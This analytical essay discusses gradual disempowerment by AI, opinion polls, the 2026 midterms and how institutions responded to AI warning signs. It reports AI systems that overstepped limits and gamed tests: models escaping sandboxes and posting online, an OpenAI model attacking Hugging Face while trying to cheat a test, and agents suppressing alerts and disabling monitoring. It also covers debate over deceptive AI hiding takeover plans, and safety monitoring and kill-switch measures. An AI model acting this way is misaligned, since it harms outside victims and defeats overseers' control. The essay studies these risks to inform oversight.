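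*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Those who rated the concentration of power gave an 18 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as now, and 11 per cent if they took practical precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. That threshold suits a disaster better than a slow loss of influence, and the forecast covers only five years. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth on severity when those with relevant expertise rated it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that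 the severity scale may miss something the experts care about.

Experts who forecast political change are also uneasy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of about 350 experts, 75 per cent expected organisations outside government to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent expected leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful of these by 2035.

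The survey whose experts come closest to describing gradual disempowerment gives no probability for it. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* reports on a non-random sample of 386 experts questioned in early 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Their greatest worry was the loss of human agency, and 56 per cent expected AI eventually to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Recommendation systems already influence many decisions, so agreeing with that wording commits an expert to little. Many made the more useful prediction that most people would accept AI's influence passively. Anderson, a senior researcher at the centre, told Columbia Gorge News that the drift "can look like 'progress' in the short term".

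By comparison, Wilbin reports that David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, where "doom" means the loss of much of what humanity values. This is one advocate's estimate, and it is far above the typical answer even among AI safety leaders.

### The November midterms

Opinions on an issue matter politically only if people rank the issue high enough to act on them. Most of these polls asked about AI alone, so they can't show how much people care about it compared with prices or immigration. The congressional elections of November 2026 are a stronger test, because candidates who misjudge how much voters care about AI can lose votes.

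AI was newly prominent in the 2026 US midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring AI safety did well.

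AI may have had little effect on the results because neither party was clearly more trusted on the issue, not because voters were indifferent. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. An issue can move votes between parties only if voters think one party would handle it better, so even someone very worried about AI had little reason to switch. The small effect on the results is therefore weak evidence that the public was lulled.

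The backlash was partly about electricity. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 29 per cent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 per cent about blackouts and 21 per cent about job loss. Support for a new data centre nearby was 37 per cent, but fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 to the monthly electricity bill and to 12 per cent if it would add $50.

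People see the amount on their bill every month and know which data centre to blame. A data centre also needs local permission, which a council can refuse. Data centres therefore meet nearly all the conditions under which gradual change lets people correct a mistake. The slow transfer of decisions to AI meets few of them, and it was not among the three main campaign themes. Job losses come closest, since Kulveit and colleagues think people begin to lose leverage when they lose work, but candidates mostly presented them as a threat to income. Safety groups did campaign for rules on AI companies, which are a form of oversight, but they were aimed more at dangerous systems than at who makes decisions in an ordinary office.

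So the elections support Jedlička's expectation of early social conflict better than the idea of a sleepwalking public. They suggest that people push back where the harm is easiest to see. That pushback could still help indirectly, since fewer data centres would slow everything else down. Transformer also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature.

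Delegation to AI extends to voting. In the AP-NORC poll, 10 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide whom to vote for. That share is small and may reflect nothing more than requests to compare two candidates. But voting is the main example of explicit alignment, so the question is worth asking again in 2028.

### A government that fell over a benefits system

The Netherlands has fought over the kind of delegation that American candidates barely mentioned. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to score applications for childcare benefits for fraud risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official then reviewed the high-risk cases without any information about why the system had flagged them. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back sums that ruined many of them. Much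 of the damage came from harsh rules and harsh officials rather than from the system.

Parents complained for years, one family at a time, before journalists and a few persistent members of parliament showed that the cases formed a pattern. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In March 2021, after a campaign dominated by the pandemic, voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest, and he stayed in office.

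Dutch society pushed back hard enough to bring down a government. But the election added little, and the correction depended on victims who could prove what had happened to them. A system that made good decisions would have had no such victims. The Dutch experience is also not an obvious deterrent elsewhere. Kennedy and colleagues found that 70 per cent of Americans would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims.

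### What a poll can detect

Polls are good evidence that the public is not indifferent to AI. The Americans surveyed seem worried but short of ways to act on it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Polls also found that 39 per cent trust neither party on AI and 57 per cent feel they have little control over its use in their lives. These respondents seem more like the laboratory employee who expects handover and keeps working than the clerk who hasn't noticed that nobody reads the refusals.

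Survey respondents can report only what they have noticed. A patient who doesn't know that an AI system ordered the waiting list can't tell a pollster about it, and the one adult in ten who can't say whether they read AI summaries is a mild example of the same problem. Pew's long-running question also asks about the "increased" use of AI, which invites people to compare the present with the recent past. The result could therefore stay at 52 per cent every year, even as people gradually handed over all their control to AI.

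Questions whose content stays fixed as AI advances would be a better test of whether the public is lulled. In a 2025 Pew survey, Kennedy and colleagues asked what role AI should play in particular activities. Sixty-one per cent accepted at least a small role in identifying criminal suspects and 46 per cent in giving people mental health support, while 73 per cent wanted none in advising people about their faith in God. No more than about a third wanted AI to play a big role in any activity on the list. Pew could ask the same questions in 2030. If far more people then accept a big role for AI in identifying suspects, while about as many as now still say that AI is moving too fast, their standards will have shifted along with the technology. If their answers haven't changed but police forces have given AI that role anyway, people will have noticed the change and been overruled.

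## Warnings that came, and what followed

Voters who worry about AI but trust neither party to deal with it may need an event that turns their worry into a decision. Supporters of releasing AI in stages expect small accidents to prompt that decision before large ones can happen. Those who think a transition that feels gradual is dangerous expect that no single event will force a choice. Enough alarming events occurred in the year to the end of November 2026 to compare both expectations with what people did.

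### Whether to expect a warning at all

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI escaping human control, argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people look to one another to learn whether alarm is appropriate. People learn little about a fire from a fire alarm, but it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because researchers had never agreed on a sign that it was close.

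A few years later, after GPT-3 appeared, alignment researchers argued online about the related question of whether people would see small cases of dangerous AI behaviour before a catastrophic one. Evan Hubinger expected no warning shot where the danger was deception, because a model with the goal of taking over could wait until it was able to succeed. He counted as warning shots only cases in which a model already in use causes obvious real-world harm, so catching a model deceiving its testers in a laboratory would not qualify.

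Another participant compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who plan one keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may see no failed attempt beforehand, even if the crew changed gradually. The same could happen with AI if systems learn to deceive, and to judge their own chances, before they become able to take over. If this is right, all three abilities could improve smoothly and the first takeover attempt could still succeed, with no earlier failure to serve as a warning.

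Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that everyone knows people often deceive one another because many do it badly and get caught. He thought a complete absence of warnings would probably mean AI abilities had jumped. He also gave numerical estimates, assuming that progress stays continuous and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of each level of damage are doing a significant amount of work.

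| Size of the warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly a loss of trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing the owner would object | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI system blows up a building and hides its plans from everyone | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | | 20% |

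Shah and the participant who raised the mutiny agreed that smaller warnings were likely, but disagreed about how people would respond. Shah expected even a modest warning to make people much more cautious, unless they were already very cautious, while the other participant expected only a moderate change.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that people will recognise a warning about AI. Writing about Sydney, the hostile personality that emerged in Bing's chatbot, he called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If something terrible happened, people would call it a disaster instead, so anyone who wants to can dismiss a warning shot as a minor bug. Sydney's threats were funny because it couldn't carry them out. People who promise to worry after a warning shot are therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them.

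Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that an event persuades only people who already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and decides that patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some of her readers replied that engineers could still learn from AI accidents, however the public interprets them, just as aviation became safer because investigators study every crash in detail.

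Elmore counts the first time she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation as a warning shot that worked on her. Polls suggest that others reacted similarly. Americans' concern about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and nobody had to be hurt for that to happen.

### Before July

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages. According to the newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, published in August 2026, Congress responded within a month with a single hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Most people had forgotten the case by the new year.

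The next disclosure, in April 2026, was much quieter. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and posted on public web pages without anyone asking it to. It did so in a 244-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* finds almost no reaction from the press or officials. The essay's complaint is fair, although Anthropic could have left the episode out if it had wanted to hide it.

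The most harmful case got even less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including files on victims of domestic violence. Small security firms reported the details. Anthropic had published a dedicated alert about the Chinese case but did not publish one about this case. In May, the security firm Dragos reported that the attacker had also broken into a large city's water utility, and that Claude had identified the utility's control systems as a target without being told to.

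On 1 July the security firm Sysdig reported what it thought was the first ransomware operation run by an AI agent from start to finish. Hardly anyone outside specialist security outlets covered it.

These events don't all show the same risk. In the Mexican and Chinese cases, people directed AI at a target, so the lesson was mainly about misuse. In the sandbox case, an AI system acted on its own but harmed nobody. None of the events was a warning shot for deception by Hubinger's definition. Together they support Gwern's view, because each was easy to dismiss for a different reason.

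### What was different about July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. The company had already told law enforcement and suspected that a leading AI laboratory was involved. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). OpenAI announced this prominently and called the incident unprecedented, but its monitoring hadn't raised the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public.

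This time people in authority reacted quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that executives across the industry pressed OpenAI for details, and that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Anthropic searched its own data and found three similar incidents. In the first week of August, Meta disclosed another, which it traced to a mistake by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

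OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a full technical report, called July a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an independent investigation the same day. This is close to the aviation model that Elmore's readers had in mind.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that officials paid attention to the July event largely because the laboratories, which have authority, this time stressed that it mattered. Officials had ignored very similar signs for months when those signs came from small firms or appeared deep in long documents. The essay concludes that people have to create warnings deliberately, by making sure that decision-makers get clear accounts of important incidents.

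A second OpenAI incident shows that who disclosed an incident can't fully explain the response to it. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had got out of a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The behaviour was similar, but the letters and bills that followed were about Hugging Face. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face was an outside company with real losses. Mexico had far more victims, but it also had a human attacker to blame. The Hugging Face attack may have stood out because it had an innocent victim and no human culprit, though a handful of cases can't settle that.

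On Shah's scale, the July incident was a moderate warning, since a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. It doesn't refute Hubinger, because the models were recklessly trying to cheat on a test, not hiding a plan until they were strong enough to carry it out.

The public's views seem to have shifted less than the officials'. About as many Americans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too quickly as had told Pew in February. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small shift, but the polls show no sign of a jump like the one after ChatGPT's release.

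### The view that the alarm was hype

Klonick, a law professor, thinks officials drew the wrong lesson from July. Admirers of AI and people who fear extinction both concluded that OpenAI's models were extremely capable, though the second group saw this as a danger. She sides with the security professionals, who concluded that OpenAI had been bad at its job. One security specialist called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", as OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test.

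Klonick objects that OpenAI's apology also advertised how powerful its product was, shortly before the company was expected to sell shares to the public. She doesn't claim that OpenAI staged anything. The remedy also brought in business of a kind, because Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for giving defenders access to its models. She borrows Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. A legislator who believes those claims will write a law about unstoppable machines. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests, none of which requires believing that AI is about to go rogue.

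Evidence published after her late-July article supports much of this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the attack because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

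The models' own tendencies also mattered. After July, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July incident, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs. The newer Astra model never did. Weak containment was therefore only part of the problem, since a model that stayed within its task would have done no damage. Astra's result is encouraging, and it is the kind of learning that supporters of iterative deployment promise. However, it comes from the developer's own test, and a model may behave better in a test than in real work.

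Klonick's argument is strongest on the law. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover a company's internal use of its own models, which is where the events of July began.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rings. Vaughan found the same sequence repeating over several years.

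1. After a flight, engineers found a sign of danger.
2. They officially recorded that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially recorded that the risk was acceptable.
5. The shuttle flew again.

In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring in a booster joint. They cut pieces out of other rings to imitate worse damage and found that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much missing, so they judged the joint safe. From 1984 they found damage more often and came to expect some. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, they saw that gas had got past the first ring, but the backup had held. A few months later they examined a joint in which the first ring had failed and gas had damaged the backup as well. A manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight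 that followed, including Challenger's last.

The evening before that launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the forecast cold. They couldn't prove that cold caused gas to leak past the rings, because a leak had also happened on a warm launch. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

Vaughan's main finding was that people had mostly followed the rules. They tested, documented and reviewed, but the baseline shifted because each review compared the latest damage with the damage they had already accepted. NASA's excellent records didn't correct this, because they contained every earlier decision that the risk was acceptable, and engineers used those decisions as evidence. Written records therefore help only if somebody compares the present with the original standard, which in this case was no damage.

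The run of successful flights was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number before Challenger's last, would still be about 38 per cent (0.96^24).

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Companies let these agents use their files and accounts, even though the underlying language models can make things up or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Rehberger thinks companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. On this view, a programmer who turns on auto-approval after months without trouble is in the position of a NASA reviewer in 1984. The comparison is closest where mistakes are hard to undo, as when the agent can send money.

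Some of Vaughan's pattern also appears at OpenAI in the months before July. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since disclosed that in late May an internal team saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. In early July the security team dealt with a related problem and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests, but the leaders handling that response didn't understand how significant the agents' behavior was.

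Vaughan also found schedule pressure at NASA, and knowledge scattered among groups that didn't share it. But nothing OpenAI has published shows anyone reviewing the warning signs and formally accepting the risk, a process central to her account. The company says the monitoring was missing because it judged a new model by what weaker ones could do. It was slow to see how much had changed, which is a simpler failure than the one Vaughan described and perhaps easier to fix.

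The incidents disclosed since July could still become routine. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A year earlier, that might have been the biggest AI story of the season.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

One answer to normalisation is to set the stopping point before anyone has a reason to move it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tries to do this by defining levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

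On 7 August, within weeks of the July incident, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, calls this the first time an AI laboratory publicly slowed a model over cybersecurity.

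OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

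The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. It required more safeguards but no pause of any set length, and the company judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its safety staff's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. NASA's launch constraint also left the decision to the organisation that wanted to launch. Unlike NASA, OpenAI did the extra work before going ahead, and it published its reasons and some of the test results.

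OpenAI's new rule for alerts may prove more important than the threshold. The company now requires automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas engineers on the eve of the Challenger launch felt they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which suggests the company is serious about it.

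Other changes are harder to assess. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. OpenAI has a good reason to revise it, since the existing version did too little about risks that arise while a company is still training and testing a model. But the company is doing so in the month when one of its models first reached the framework's highest level, Critical. Whether the revision strengthens or weakens the commitment depends on what the new text requires at Critical and on who decides that a model has met the requirement.

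The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety. No one appears to have lost a job, but it is unclear whether a single group still looks at all the risks together. The leaders who handled the early July problem at OpenAI lacked that kind of complete view.

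Altman has also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, after Amodei proposed it, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Altman has not yet given them this access, but METR's complaint about the evidence that Anthropic withheld shows why it would matter.

### Congress and the courts

Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut these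 systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. Someone could argue that the attack stopped being a test once it reached another company's servers, but the role of an unreleased model would still be an obstacle to coverage. Klonick had described this gap in July.

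| Bill | What it would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut down the largest AI systems, and let the government order it | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to install a way for people to shut a system down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set national standards for identifying agents, watching them and withdrawing their access | Introduced in the House |
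| FRONTIER Act | Set up federal oversight of the most advanced AI, and limit what states may add | Introduced in the House; its sponsors are revising the limits on states |

By November, Congress had passed none of these bills. Giella finds plenty of enthusiasm for oversight but little movement towards federal standards. Lieu wants his bill passed before the new Congress takes over in January, and his party has since elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House. The new Democratic majorities in both houses could help later, though Trump threatened before the midterms to veto Democratic legislation if Republicans lost control. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, opposes a kill switch. He thinks AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he prefers mandatory monitoring.

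It is normal for legislation to take more than four months, so it would be unfair to call July a failed warning on this evidence alone. The government also had ways to restrain models before July. Klonick notes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. But officials had not used such measures to regulate how companies test models internally.

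California has gone furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling its practices a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change them and give up any profits from them, Boone reports. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If Bonta wins, which may take years, a court could impose duties that the company can't rewrite on its own.

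Shah and the researcher who brought up the mutiny had disagreed about how much a modest warning would change. So far, events have favored the researcher's view. The events of July led one company to pause some of its training for weeks and pay for much closer monitoring, and led others to search their own records. They also led to one major lawsuit and several bills. In November, OpenAI's leaders called for agreed limits on superintelligence, though July was probably only one reason. Caution increased more than it had after any earlier incident, but by the end of November it depended mostly on companies choosing to maintain it.

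### Dangers that produce no incident

All the events from November 2025 to July 2026 involved computer security, and so did most of what followed. Sudden incidents like these are good warnings of sudden dangers, and they have given the world at least a little practice for an abrupt takeover. A system that breaks into one company today might break into a power grid later, and people can respond by strengthening barriers, watching for intrusions and keeping a way to shut systems down.

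A slow transfer of influence may never produce a comparable event. If an AI system drafts a few more of a ministry's rules each year, and the rules are good, no attack ever happens. A kill switch wouldn't help, because nobody would want to use it. The system would be running the payroll and answering the public, and switching it off would hurt the people the switch was meant to protect. The shutdown rules being debated in Congress depend on people knowing when something has gone wrong and being able to manage without the system afterwards, and gradual disempowerment would remove both conditions.

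Commitments to act at fixed thresholds have the same gap. OpenAI's safety leads cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of which involve abilities that a laboratory can test before releasing a model. How far people have stopped making their own decisions is a fact about the users, which no test of the model will reveal. Self-improvement comes closest, because people are handing AI research over to AI, but the concern there is mainly how fast AI might improve.

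The response to a sudden danger can speed up the gradual loss of human control. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its new monitoring begins with automated detectors, which pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators, with people at the end of the chain. This is sensible when agents act faster than anyone can read, but it also means that after the most alarming incident so far, the company gave AI a larger part in overseeing AI. Kulveit and colleagues had warned that solving one problem can weaken human influence elsewhere.

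Slow harms sometimes surface as scandals, as in the Dutch benefits affair, but only when there are victims who can complain. If people lose influence but remain comfortable, the closest thing to a warning may be an ordinary breakdown. In November 2026 a run of failures disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States. Giella reports that officials found no cyberattack behind the failures, but that they still added to public worry about AI, so people can become alarmed by events that AI may not have caused. If an AI service that a ministry relied on failed for a week, the ministry would learn whether its staff could still do the work themselves. Switching the service off for a planned week each year would show the same thing with much less disruption.
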